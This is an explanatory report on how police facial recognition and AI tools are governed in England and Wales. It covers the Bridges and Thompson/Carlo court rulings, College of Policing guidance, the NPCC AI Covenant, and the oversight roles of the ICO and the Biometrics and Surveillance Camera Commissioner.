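# How police AI and facial recognition are governed in England and Wales: the College of Policing, the NPCC, the Home Office and the regulators

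## The technology, the law and the bodies involved

Facial recognition software turns the features of a face into numbers and compares them with numbers from other images. Police forces in England and Wales have had a national facial recognition tool since 2014. They use the technology to identify people in crime-scene footage, check someone's identity in the street, and find wanted people in crowds. Parliament has not passed an Act specifically to govern this use. Forces rely on their general powers, on data protection, human rights and equality law, and on policies written by the police. The Home Office calls this arrangement a "patchwork" in a 2025 paper, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. Much of the same general law governs other AI tools in policing, but two cases about facial recognition have done the most to show how far a force's own written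 policy can make up for the lack of specific legislation.

### Three uses of facial recognition

Investigators use retrospective facial recognition after an event to compare a face from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media with photographs of people the police have arrested. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), forces run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, a shared store of police records. A trained operator checks the results before an investigating officer sees them.

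Live facial recognition (LFR) compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a watchlist, which is a set of images of the people the police are looking for in that deployment. Thirteen forces had used it by November 2025. Many deployments use marked vans, but the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, has begun mounting cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met planned to bring the same system to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

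Operator-initiated facial recognition lets an officer photograph someone with a mobile app and check the picture against custody images without arresting them first. Only South Wales Police and Gwent Police were using it in late 2025. In November 2026 the Met gave it to 100 officers for a trial, which the campaign group Privacy International (2026) reported would last six months. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that has led much of the opposition to police facial recognition, objected that the app permits intrusive scans without consent.

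The three tools differ in law mostly in whose faces the software processes. With the retrospective and handheld tools, an officer chooses a particular face to search for, while LFR processes the face of everyone who walks past, nearly all of whom are of no interest to the police. Both leading court cases are about LFR.

### How a live deployment works

A deployment starts with a written authorisation. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body that sets police standards, calls for an officer of at least superintendent rank to give it, or an inspector in an emergency. Staff then compile the watchlist, largely from custody photographs, and the software converts each photograph into a numerical template. Watchlists have grown a great deal since South Wales Police's first trials, from 2017 to 2019, which used lists of 400 to 800 people. The Met's recent lists hold between 10,000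 and 17,000, according to Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, who study the use of AI in criminal justice.

Officers put up signs and switch on the cameras. The software finds each face in the video, makes a template of it, and compares that template with every one on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a preset threshold triggers an alert. Most systems let the user change the threshold. Raising it reduces the number of innocent people flagged but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed.

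The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm that the Met and South Wales Police use. It found an 89% chance of spotting a person on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000, the chance of a false alert for a passer-by was at worst 1 in 6,000. At that rate the Croydon pilot would have produced about 78 false alerts, though the Home Office says the rate in practice has been far lower. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity at the settings the police use. Oswald and colleagues point out that this result holds for a threshold of 0.6 under test conditions, and that lowering the threshold introduced racial bias.

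When an alert comes, a trained member of staff compares the two images. If the images appear to match, nearby officers may approach the person and decide what to do next. An alert alone does not justify an arrest, and the officer still needs reasonable grounds.

When there is no match, the system immediately and automatically deletes the passer-by's template. In its guidance, the College tells forces to delete false alerts as soon as possible and within 31 days. Forces also delete the watchlist after each operation. These deletions protect privacy but limit scrutiny. Oswald and colleagues observe that once a watchlist has been deleted, no outsider can check how the police compiled it or whom the cameras missed.

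### Who answers to whom

Each force decides whether to deploy the technology. The Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011 puts each force outside London under the direction and control of its chief constable, and the Met under its Commissioner. Under the principle of operational independence, ministers and local politicians cannot order a particular arrest or camera deployment. An elected police and crime commissioner, or in some areas a mayor, sets the force's budget and priorities and holds its chief to account for the results. The College's LFR guidance advises forces to keep this oversight separate from operational decisions where possible.

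The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, pays for much of the technology, proposes legislation, and requires independent bias testing of any algorithm it supplies or funds. The College of Policing, which works at arm's length from the department, publishes Authorised Professional Practice, official guidance that forces are expected to follow but that is not legislation. Chief constables agree common policy through the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates them but does not command them.

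Several regulators are separate from the police. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, including against police forces. The Home Secretary appoints the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (BSCC), who oversees police retention of DNA and fingerprints and promotes a code of practice on public cameras but cannot enforce it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) upholds equality and human rights law and can join court cases to do so. There is also an inspectorate of constabulary, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct deals with police misconduct. The Home Office's factsheet calls the oversight "fragmented".

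### The law that applies now

The police's power to use facial recognition comes from the common law, the rules that judges have developed. The common law allows the police to obtain and store information to keep the peace and to prevent and detect crime, but not to use intrusive methods such as entering private property. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 separately allows them to photograph people in custody and use the pictures. Secret surveillance needs authorisation under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 and is not covered here.

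The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public body to breach the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, and scanning a face interferes with it even if the system deletes the data a moment later. A force can justify the interference only if it is "in accordance with the law" and proportionate. The first test requires accessible rules that let people foresee how the police will use the power and protect them from arbitrary decisions. The second requires that the aim is important enough, the measure serves it, no less intrusive measure would achieve it acceptably, and the benefit to the community justifies the intrusion on the individual. Articles 10 and 11, on expression and assembly, impose similar tests where cameras might deter people from protesting.

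Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers the use of personal data for law enforcement. Using biometric data to identify someone counts as "sensitive processing". Without the person's consent, a force may do it only if it is strictly necessary for a law enforcement purpose, it meets a condition listed in the Act, and the force already has an appropriate policy document. For high-risk uses, the force must first complete a data protection impact assessment, setting out the risks to people's rights and how it will reduce them.

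The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires a police force to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty concerns process and does not dictate the outcome. It applies before a policy starts and for as long as the policy runs. The force cannot delegate the duty, and it must obtain any relevant information it lacks.

The Home Secretary issues the Surveillance Camera Code under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, and chief officers must have regard to it. Departing from the Code is not in itself an offence or a civil wrong, but a court may take into account a failure to have regard to it.

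The Home Office concedes that the rules are hard to follow. It says a Croydon resident who wanted to understand the cameras on the high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the force's own policy, legal documents and impact assessments.

### Bridges: why written policy became decisive

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought the first test case, supported by the campaign group Liberty. He said he had been near South Wales Police's LFR cameras twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. Because the system deletes unmatched faces, nobody could check whether it had scanned him, but the force accepted for the purposes of the case that it had captured his image. In the shopping street, the police watchlist contained images of one person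 suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 other suspects. The system produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests.

A lower court dismissed the claim in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* in 2019. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2020 on three of five grounds.

The central ground was whether the interference with Article 8 was "in accordance with the law". By then both sides agreed that the police had the power to use LFR. The judges accepted that more intrusive powers need more precise rules, and they placed LFR somewhere between photographing people in public and keeping their DNA. It was new and automated, handled sensitive data, and captured large numbers of people whom the police had no reason to look for. By that standard, the rules did not sufficiently limit who could go on a watchlist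 or where cameras could be used. One force document allowed watchlists to include people "where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police. For camera locations, the force could offer little more than a statement that it had used LFR at every type of event, from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas, which described past practice without setting a limit. Because both decisions were left to individual officers, the use was unlawful.

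The same judges rejected Bridges's argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, since the effect on him was negligible and did not carry more weight because others had also been scanned. The deployments were still unlawful because, although the officers had used the power with restraint, the law did not require them to.

The data protection ground succeeded because the force's impact assessment had wrongly assumed that there was no breach of Article 8. The court declined to rule on the force's policy document for sensitive processing because the deployments predated the 2018 Act and the force had since revised the document.

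The equality ground succeeded on its own merits, and it has practical consequences for any force that buys AI. South Wales Police had never checked whether the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. The force argued that a person checked each alert, but the judges replied that people also misidentify faces. The force also cited an officer's review of 290 alerts, which showed no obvious racial pattern. That review could not rule out bias, because nobody knew the ethnicity of the people who had passed without triggering an alert. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The court thought this might be understandable, but held that it did not relieve the force of its own duty.

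Bridges won a declaration that the use had been unlawful, but not a ban, and South Wales Police did not seek to appeal. The judges held that a force's own published policies can count as "law" for Article 8, and did not say that Parliament had to legislate. They left open whether the missing criteria belonged in local policies or a national document. A force could therefore make its use of LFR lawful, at least on this point, by setting out in a published policy who it would look for and where.

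### Thompson and Carlo: the test of a written policy

The next major case concerned whether the Met's written policy was detailed enough. On 23 February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* reports that the stop lasted more than 20 minutes, although he had shown several identity documents. He and Silkie Carlo, the group's director, began a legal challenge that May. The Met reviewed its policy and in September 2024 adopted a narrower one, which no longer allowed watchlists to include broad groups such as victims and associates of wanted people. It also paid Thompson a settlement. The court heard the case in January 2026 and considered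 only the new policy.

The EHRC intervened to argue that the Met's policy was incompatible with Articles 8, 10 and 11, though it accepted that LFR could be valuable to the police, as Local Government Lawyer reported. The Independent's *Met Police's live facial recognition policy is 'unlawful', watchdog warns* reported the EHRC's concern about a "chilling effect" at protests. The EHRC also gave evidence that the police positively identified, on average, 0.06% of the people on a watchlist.

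On 21 April 2026 two High Court judges dismissed the claim in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The official summary explains why they thought the policy had fixed the problems identified in *Bridges*. The policy permits live facial recognition (LFR) in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations such as major events, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. It also sets criteria for watchlists and locations, and requires senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment for each deployment.

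The main dispute was over hotspots. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the Met lays a grid of hexagons over London and scores each one on three years of crime data. Those in the top quarter for their local command area count as hotspots. The policy also lets the Met draw on "operational experience", which the claimants said let officers choose as they pleased. The judges read the phrase to mean the Met's collective, evidence-based knowledge, applied within the criteria, rather than an officer's hunch.

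The claimants' larger complaint was that the criteria were so wide that they allowed cameras across most of London. The court refused to admit their expert reports on this point because it considered that the lawfulness of a power depends on whether clear rules constrain its use, not on its breadth. Together, Bridges and the 2026 judgment mean that a force can set the legal limits on its own conduct, and that those limits may be broad as long as they are clear. The Met tightened its policy in 2024 without a change in the law, and could presumably loosen it the same way, subject to proportionality and the equality duty.

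The claimants did not argue that the Met's policy was disproportionate and brought no claim under the equality duty, so neither issue has yet been tested against the policy. The judges said that the risk of race discrimination had been "no more than faintly asserted". They noticed that two watchlists were exactly the same size, which suggested that the Met had reused one list at different locations, but how officers applied the policy was outside the case. They also declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, saying that to do so would be speculation.

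Proportionality looks like the most important of these gaps. In Bridges the Court of Appeal weighed only the effect on one man, because he had complained only of what happened to him. It added that a court hearing a challenge to a general policy might need to weigh the effect on everyone the policy affects. For the Met, that would mean weighing the 4.2 million faces scanned in 2025, on Big Brother Watch's figure, against results such as the 962 arrests the force recorded from LFR in the year to September 2025, which no court has yet done.

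Thompson said he would seek to appeal. No ruling on an appeal had emerged by early December 2026, so the judgment stands. It covers only one force's policy, and the other forces that use LFR still have to show that their own policies meet the same test.

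## The police's own rules: College of Policing guidance and the NPCC's AI Covenant

The College of Policing published national guidance on live facial recognition in 2022 and on AI more generally in 2025. Chief constables have also agreed principles for AI through the NPCC. Forces can use these documents to write their own facial recognition policies, but how much the documents constrain a force depends largely on its chief constable.

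### What force the College's guidance has

The College of Policing calls Authorised Professional Practice (APP) the strongest guidance it issues. It explains APP's status in *Using APP and guidelines* (2013, last updated August 2024). The College expects everyone in policing to take the relevant APP into account, but APP is "not mandated". Officers may depart from it for operational, ethical or situational reasons if they have a clear rationale, and the force or the individual is then liable for the consequences. The College writes "must" where legislation already requires something, and "should" where strong evidence or expert agreement supports an approach. Most of the guidance on live facial recognition (LFR) uses "should".

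Nobody enforces APP directly. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, expects officers and staff to have regard to it, according to its *Authorised professional practice (APP)*. The College says that inspectors, complaints bodies, public inquiries and courts often use APP as a basis for their reviews. A force that departs from APP without a good reason may therefore be held to account if something goes wrong, but the departure is not in itself unlawful.

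A statutory code of practice carries more weight. Under section 39A of the Police Act 1996, the College can issue one with the Home Secretary's approval, and chief officers must then have regard to it. They don't have to follow it in every case, but ignoring it altogether would break the law. The *Code of Practice on Armed Policing* has this status, and forces use it together with a separate APP. The College issued its rules on LFR and AI as APP and ordinary guidance, so section 39A does not require chief officers to have regard to them.

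APP can still gain some legal weight when a force adopts it. Devon and Cornwall Police, for example, list the College's LFR guidance among the rules their deployments will follow. Because a force's published policy can count as "law" under *Bridges*, a force that adopts the APP in its policy and then disregards it presumably takes a legal risk as well as inviting criticism from inspectors.

### The 2022 guidance on live facial recognition

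The College published its LFR guidance on 22 March 2022 to address the problems identified in *Bridges*. *Live facial recognition technology guidance published* (College of Policing, 2022) states that the College had consulted the public, the police, regulators and campaign groups. The guidance covers only the open use of LFR by police to find people on a watchlist. It does not cover retrospective searches, handheld checks, systems run by private companies or tracking a person across a network of cameras.

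The College of Policing describes three main purposes:

- finding and arresting people wanted for offences
- keeping people who may cause harm out of an area, such as those under football banning orders
- finding people who may be at risk or pose a risk to others, such as missing people, stalkers and terrorists.

The College presents these as examples of what forces already do, so they are not a closed list. The guidance sets tighter limits on who forces can put on a watchlist and where they can place the cameras.

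The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022) allows forces to include images of people wanted by the courts, people suspected of committing or being about to commit an offence, and people whose presence at the location would breach bail conditions or a court order. Forces may also include missing people at increased risk and anyone who presents a risk of harm to themselves or others. The final and most disputed category covers victims, people with important information, and close associates of people in certain other categories.

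Staff should load the images no more than 24 hours before the deployment starts, and record whether the list includes anyone under 18, anyone under 13, or anyone with a disability that might affect how the software performs. Studies have found that facial recognition is worse at recognising young children and more likely to confuse one with another. Officers should therefore take legal and technical advice before asking to add a child under 13.

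A force should use LFR only when less intrusive methods are not a viable way to achieve its aim. The authorising officer must be satisfied that the deployment is "necessary (not just desirable)" and proportionate. The force should also have reasonable grounds to suspect that at least one person on the watchlist will be at the chosen place at the chosen time, and should record those grounds in terms an outsider could understand. This last test would be demanding for a short watchlist, but easy to meet on almost any busy street when the list has 10,000 or more people, as in the Met's recent deployments.

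The officer who authorises a deployment should not also run it on the ground, and a third person should oversee the force's use of live facial recognition as a whole. If an inspector authorises an urgent deployment, a superintendent must hear about it as soon as practicable and can stop it. Each force should set a target for false alerts and publish a register of its deployments.

Forces should announce deployments on their websites and social media unless a critical threat makes that impractical. Under *Where*, the College of Policing's guidance on locations, they should also put up signs far enough ahead for people to exercise "their right not to walk into" the area the cameras cover. Chief officers should involve their police and crime commissioner in overseeing the force's use of LFR.

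### The dispute over witnesses

The College says forces should put victims, potential witnesses and associates on a watchlist only "by exception", with a specific intelligence case and a written rationale. It tells officers to bear in mind that victims and witnesses may have decided not to come forward. In one of its examples, the only CCTV footage of a gang-related knife attack does not show the attackers' faces but does show bystanders who probably saw what happened. The police could use LFR to look for the bystanders.

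Two weeks after publication, Fraser Sampson, then the commissioner, objected to this in *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the College of Policing*. He argued that a witness is normally someone who has agreed to help, so the police already know who they are. He said that approaching a person "solely because someone's surveillance system thinks they were present" would be a "somewhat sinister development". He accepted that retrospective facial recognition might help after a terrorist attack or natural disaster, but warned that a loosely worded exception could come to cover everything. He also asked whether a judge, instead of a senior police officer, should approve LFR deployments, and said that the wider change in policing needed a parliamentary debate.

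Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had raised the same concern in the House of Lords two days earlier. According to Parallel Parliament's *Live Facial Recognition* (2022), the minister, Baroness Williams, disagreed with everything he had said and replied that forces delete watchlists after use, so there was no continuing data protection issue. Her reply covered how long the police keep the images, but not whether they should look for witnesses in this way. *‘Clear and comprehensive’ guidance on LFR should be commended despite concerns* (Jacques, 2022) reported a reply to Sampson from Rob Watts, the head of a facial recognition company, who praised the College for its work on "a challenging issue".

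The guidance contains a better reply. Sampson's predecessor had accepted in 2020 that the police might need LFR to find victims, witnesses and associates, and the requirement for a written rationale should keep such searches rare. But in the knife attack example, the police could still search for people who have done nothing wrong and may not want to be found, which was Sampson's objection.

The College of Policing does not appear to have changed the substance of the guidance since publishing it in 2022. In June 2026 the overview page, *Live facial recognition* (2022), still showed only the original publication date. The live facial recognition entry in the College's *Latest changes to APP* records a change from "Her Majesty" to "His Majesty". The Met removed victims and associates from its policy in 2024, so London's rule is now narrower than the national one. The guidance also predates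 the Met's cameras on lampposts and the 2026 judgment on the Met's policy.

### The 2025 guidance on data and AI

On 17 June 2025 the College published two more pieces of APP, one on data-driven technologies and one on data ethics, and a practical guide to building AI tools (College of Policing, *New technology guidance and APPs published*, 2025).

The APP on data-driven technologies applies to AI and automated decision-making, including tools that use biometric data. It therefore covers the uses of facial recognition that the LFR guidance leaves out, though in much less detail. The College of Policing's *Introduction* (2025) divides a project into three stages: understanding the problem and possible solutions, adapting a technology to police work, and deploying and monitoring it. For facial recognition, a force should record the similarity threshold it uses and its evidence for choosing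 it. A force can do less where it judges that the effect on people will be "nil or minimal", so it need not fully assess minor office software. This also leaves the force to judge first how much scrutiny it needs.

The College of Policing's *Data ethics principles* (2025) covers fairness, transparency, evidence and respect for rights. Its most specific rule is that a person must make the final decision where a tool's output could affect individuals or communities. The College's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) explains that the data ethics APP incorporates the NPCC's Covenant, which makes the chiefs' principles part of the College's strongest form of guidance.

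The College of Policing's practical guide, *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025), "does not introduce new obligations", but it is useful because it sets out who should do what during a project.

When the College consulted on the draft APPs, Privacy International argued that forces should already have been assessing their technology against the laws listed in the drafts, and that their existing deployments suggested they were not. It also doubted that the guidance would lead officers to lawful decisions. Much of the guidance does restate existing legal duties. Its additions are mostly procedural, such as testing before deployment, a public record of the decision, and a senior person with the authority to stop a tool that is causing problems.

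### The AI Covenant and the documents built on it

All members of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) endorsed its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* on 28 September 2023. Everyone who develops or uses AI in policing "must give due regard" to the covenant's principles. UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI* lists six of them and says that chief constables and police and crime commissioners are responsible for upholding them.

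The NPCC later extended the principles in its AI strategy. techUK's *Demystifying the adoption of AI in police forces across England & Wales* (2025), a report from the technology industry's trade association, explains how the strategy applies the original six:

- **Lawful:** every use of AI complies with the law and with applicable standards.
- **Transparent:** forces are as open as possible by default. The public should know when a force uses AI, and an outside party should be able to examine the algorithm and its data.
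- **Explainable:** a person can understand why the system produced a result.
- **Responsible:** the force states what it intends to achieve before it deploys a tool to the public, so that it can track the results.
- **Accountable:** one trained person answers for how the system operates and what it produces.
- **Robust:** the force uses the tool only for the purpose for which it was designed, trained and authorised, and with sound data.

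The strategy adds two principles. Forces should have rigorous evidence that a tool works before they deploy it, or run an academic trial if no such evidence exists, and the tool should offer value for money.

Although the Covenant uses the word "must", it is an agreement among chief constables, and the NPCC has no power to command a chief who breaks it. The police's national standards platform lists the Covenant (2023) with "no grading applied". Forces can give it more weight by adopting it, as with APP. Surrey Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, shared with Sussex, covers data management and cyber security and relies on the Covenant for other principles on using AI.

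In Science & Technology in Policing's *Police Industry Charter*, suppliers also commit to the NPCC's principles and to making products that the police can fully understand and explain. The second commitment is relevant to *Bridges*, where the manufacturer would not disclose its training data. A force would be safer putting this requirement in its contract.

Two further documents give practical advice on applying the principles. The College refers forces to the NPCC's 2025 AI Playbook for help with data protection, the skills a project needs, and what to tell the public. The Responsible AI Checklist gives forces questions to ask about a product, with examples of red, orange and green flag answers. The NPCC developed it with PROBabLE Futures, a university research project on AI in law enforcement. According to the Society of Evidence Based Policing's *Beyond Responsible AI*, the checklist is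 increasingly a condition of funding. A force that skips it could therefore lose money for its project, which is the closest thing to a sanction in any of these documents.

In March 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) appointed Alex Murray, then a temporary chief constable, as its first national lead for AI (*NPCC welcomes first ever lead for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024).

PoliceAI, the national centre that followed, has more practical ways to influence forces. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* described plans for it to develop and test products, then offer those that met its standards to every force, with training and support. A public registry would show people how their local force uses AI. The centre launched on 10 June 2026, according to the Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline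 time, speed up justice* (2026). Free or cheap access to tested tools may do more than another set of principles to get forces to follow common standards.

### What happens when a force buys an AI tool

Suppose a force wants to buy software that scores domestic abuse cases by risk, so that officers can reach the most dangerous ones first. The table shows the main rules at each step and who decides.

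| Step | Main rules | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | College's AI guide; data-driven technologies APP | Project lead, working with the force's AI lead |
| Assess the risks | Data protection and equality law; Police Digital Service guidance | Specialists assess; the chief constable remains legally responsible |
| Get ethical scrutiny | College's AI guide; AI Covenant | Ethics committee advises |
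| Choose and buy the product | Responsible AI Checklist | Chief constable |
| Test it | Data-driven technologies APP | Project lead, with data protection and information risk officers |
| Put it into use | Data-driven technologies APP; College's AI guide | Chief constable, with the head of information security |
| Act on a score | Data ethics APP | The officer or staff member handling the case |

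The project lead begins by showing that the force has a problem AI would help to solve. Under the College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* (2025), the force should then ask a national body, such as the NPCC or the Home Office, whether others have tested something similar. It should also check that it has enough staff to act on the scores, because a faster assessment is of little use if nobody can respond to it. A ready-made product is quicker to obtain, but the force will have less scope to train it on local data or correct bias.

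The data protection officer carries out the data protection impact assessment, and the delivery team assesses the effects on equality. Both assessments help the force meet legal duties, which, unlike guidance, it cannot depart from. The information security officer assesses the security risks, and the Police Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment v1.0* (2025) provides a method for doing so.

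This tool could affect people's safety, so the College of Policing would strongly encourage the force to consult an independent ethics committee. The College's *Governance* (2025) recommends that the office of the police and crime commissioner, a post the government plans to abolish, convene the committee. The force should tell that office about the tool before deploying it, and should record the committee's advice and what effect it had. But the College describes independent scrutiny as "advisory" and leaves the decision to the chief constable.

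The College of Policing's *Selecting and working with suppliers* (2025) recommends that forces use the Responsible AI Checklist when they approach suppliers, and ask separately about security, including whether the supplier will keep police data in the UK. The chief constable authorises the purchase. The College's *Getting started* (2025) advises forces to test the product on their own data, however the supplier trained it. The College's *Embed* (2025) calls for tests on past cases and then in real conditions. If the tool neither works better than the existing approach nor provides a new capability, the project lead should consider sending it back for redesign or ending the project.

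Under the College of Policing's *Suggested roles and responsibilities* (2025), the chief constable must authorise the tool's use and the head of information security must authorise its deployment before it goes live. The force should publish the decision unless the project is too sensitive. Once the tool is in use, the person handling each case decides whether to follow the score, and a senior member of the force monitors the tool and can halt it.

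The guidance gives nobody outside the force a veto. If an ethics committee advises against a tool, the chief constable can still buy it after recording the advice. The binding limits come from the law and the Information Commissioner.

### How much practice differs between forces

The College wants a nationally consistent approach to LFR, but expects each force to write its own policy to suit local crime and priorities. One result is that the Met's policy differs from the national guidance on victims and associates. Each force also sets its own target for false alerts.

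The use of other AI tools is also uneven. techUK found in late 2025 that every force used some AI but a few had most of the advanced systems, which it called a "patchwork quilt". It still described the governance as strong, citing the Covenant, the checklist and the College's guidance. That was mainly a judgment about the documents, and techUK acknowledged that there were no national figures on which tools forces had adopted or what the results were.

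Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) concludes that the adoption of AI was moving faster than the rules. It draws on interviews with police officers, officials, lawyers and suppliers by researchers from PROBabLE Futures, the project that helped to write the checklist. The researchers identified 70 AI tools across the criminal justice system of England and Wales, of which 27 were in live use and about 34 were on trial. They found benefits in areas such as transcription and redaction where forces had designed and evaluated the tools carefully.

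They also found that human review often existed "in name only", which is a serious problem for the College's guidance because it relies on a person to make the final decision. Greater accuracy may not solve this, because people tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right and so are more likely to miss its rare mistakes.

Temitope Lawal, the lead author, said that before this research there had been no single place to find out which AI systems were in use. The researchers recommended mandatory public registries. PoliceAI's planned registry could meet part of that need if forces have to report all their tools to it. Without a complete list, outsiders cannot tell which tools a force has bought, or check whether it followed the Covenant when it bought them.

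## What the Information Commissioner and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner can do

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can order a police force to stop using facial recognition. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (BSCC) can advise a force or criticise it in public, but cannot order it to do anything. Both depend heavily on what the police and the Home Office tell them. The ICO learned of racial bias in a national police search tool in 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office did.

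### How data protection law applies to facial recognition

Under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a force has to show that any use of live, retrospective or handheld facial recognition is strictly necessary. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, submitted in February 2026, lists what this involves. The technology must work for the purpose, its use must be proportionate, and there must be no less intrusive way to get the same result. The force must also be open about its use, keep the data secure, and take steps to find and remove bias.

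A force that wants to use live facial recognition (LFR) cameras on a high street to find wanted shoplifters would need evidence that LFR finds enough of them to matter. It would also need to explain why officers carrying photographs could not do the job.

If the data protection impact assessment identifies a high risk that the force cannot reduce, the force must consult the ICO before going ahead, and the ICO can issue a warning. Once the system is running, the force must log how people use it, including each time someone consults, alters, discloses or erases data.

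The ICO first applied these rules to LFR in detail in 2019, after investigating the trials by South Wales Police and the Met. In a formal opinion for police forces, the ICO (2019) treated every scan as sensitive processing, even if the system deletes the template immediately. It considered targeted, time-limited deployments based on intelligence more likely to be strictly necessary than blanket ones. It also called for a binding statutory code, which did not exist seven years later. The opinion did not bind forces or courts. The ICO told Computer Weekly that it also intervened in *Bridges* on the claimant's side.

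### The ICO's powers

If a force breaks data protection law, the ICO can use several powers:

- **Information notice:** demand specific information or documents.
- **Assessment notice:** carry out a compulsory audit.
- **Reprimand:** formally find that the force broke the law, and recommend or require changes.
- **Enforcement notice:** order the force to fix a breach, which can mean stopping the processing.
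- **Penalty notice:** fine the force, up to a legal maximum of £17.5 million.

The ICO can also prosecute people who unlawfully obtain, disclose or delete data. Since 2022 its policy has been to fine public bodies only in the most serious cases, partly because the money would come out of public services.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the ICO new powers to compel a witness to attend an interview and to commission a technical report, which could be useful in a dispute over an algorithm's error rates. The Act also transfers the ICO's powers from one person, the Information Commissioner, to an Information Commission run by a board with a chair and a chief executive. This changes how the regulator makes decisions, but not what the police have to do to comply.

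### Audits of police forces

The ICO has relied mostly on audits to supervise police facial recognition. In August 2025 it published the results of its first audit, which covered South Wales Police and Gwent Police (ICO, 2025). Both live and retrospective use received the highest rating, "high", according to Swansea Bay News' *Watchdog gives high marks to South Wales Police over facial recognition use*. The auditors found that the rules were clear, watchlist images were lawfully obtained and every retrospective search was reviewed. Computer Weekly noted that the ICO had agreed the scope with the forces in advance, and that the published summary gave few specifics.

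The ICO published results for Essex and Leicestershire in March 2026, in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that Essex was rated "reasonable" for LFR and "high" for retrospective searches. But Essex had already paused its live deployments, and its internal boards were monitoring the risks of inaccuracy and bias. The ratings measure how well a force manages personal data, not whether its software treats everyone equally.

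The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) listed West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester as the remaining police forces to audit. The Met was not on the list, although it scanned millions of faces in 2025.

The ICO published its overall findings in August 2026. Winson reported in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that compliance was inconsistent across five audited forces. Forces needed clearer senior oversight, better training, and better records of where personal data came from and who received it. They also needed to check the accuracy of their systems and make sure images for retrospective searches came from appropriate sources and were not kept too long. The ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

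Compliance was better for live than for retrospective facial recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This may be because the courts and the College of Policing have given live use far more attention.

The ICO has used stronger powers against the Met, but over a different technology. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the ICO issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice in October 2026. Officers had used Auror, a platform on which retailers share shoplifting reports and CCTV footage, for 18 months without the force's approval. In 2024 they uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18, according to *Free to use, never approved* (Heaton, 2026).

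Facial recognition would probably be a harder case, because forces generally authorise and document their deployments. The ICO would have to challenge a force's judgment about what is strictly necessary. When the ICO listed its main work on police data and facial recognition in February 2026, the only enforcement notice it mentioned was one from 2022 against Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of images of faces from the internet.

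### The two roles of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner

The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 created two commissioners, one for biometrics and one for surveillance cameras. One person has held both posts since 2021.

In the biometrics role, the commissioner reviews police decisions to keep someone's DNA and fingerprints on national security grounds. The commissioner also decides whether the police can keep those of certain people arrested for a serious offence but never charged. The role does not cover photographs of faces, so the commissioner has no power to decide which of about 19 million searchable custody photographs the police keep. William Webster wrote in *Home Office Consultation*, his response to the government as commissioner, that the retention of these images had also concerned his predecessors.

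In the camera role, the commissioner promotes the Surveillance Camera Code, which the Home Secretary first issued in 2013. The Code has 12 principles. An authority should use cameras only for a specified purpose that meets a pressing need, consider their effect on privacy, and be as open as possible about them. It should have clear rules and a named person responsible, restrict access to the images, and delete them when it no longer needs them. Other principles cover technical standards, security, regular reviews and the usefulness of the images as evidence. The last principle, the most relevant to facial recognition, requires any database used for matching to be accurate and up to date.

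The Home Office revised the Code in 2021, after the ruling in *Bridges*. The new version advises chief officers to publish the categories of people they will look for and their criteria for choosing locations, set up an authorisation process, and consider whether the algorithm could disadvantage protected groups.

Police forces, police and crime commissioners and local authorities in England and Wales must have regard to the Code. They should have a good reason for departing from it, and either side in a civil or criminal case can use the Code as evidence.

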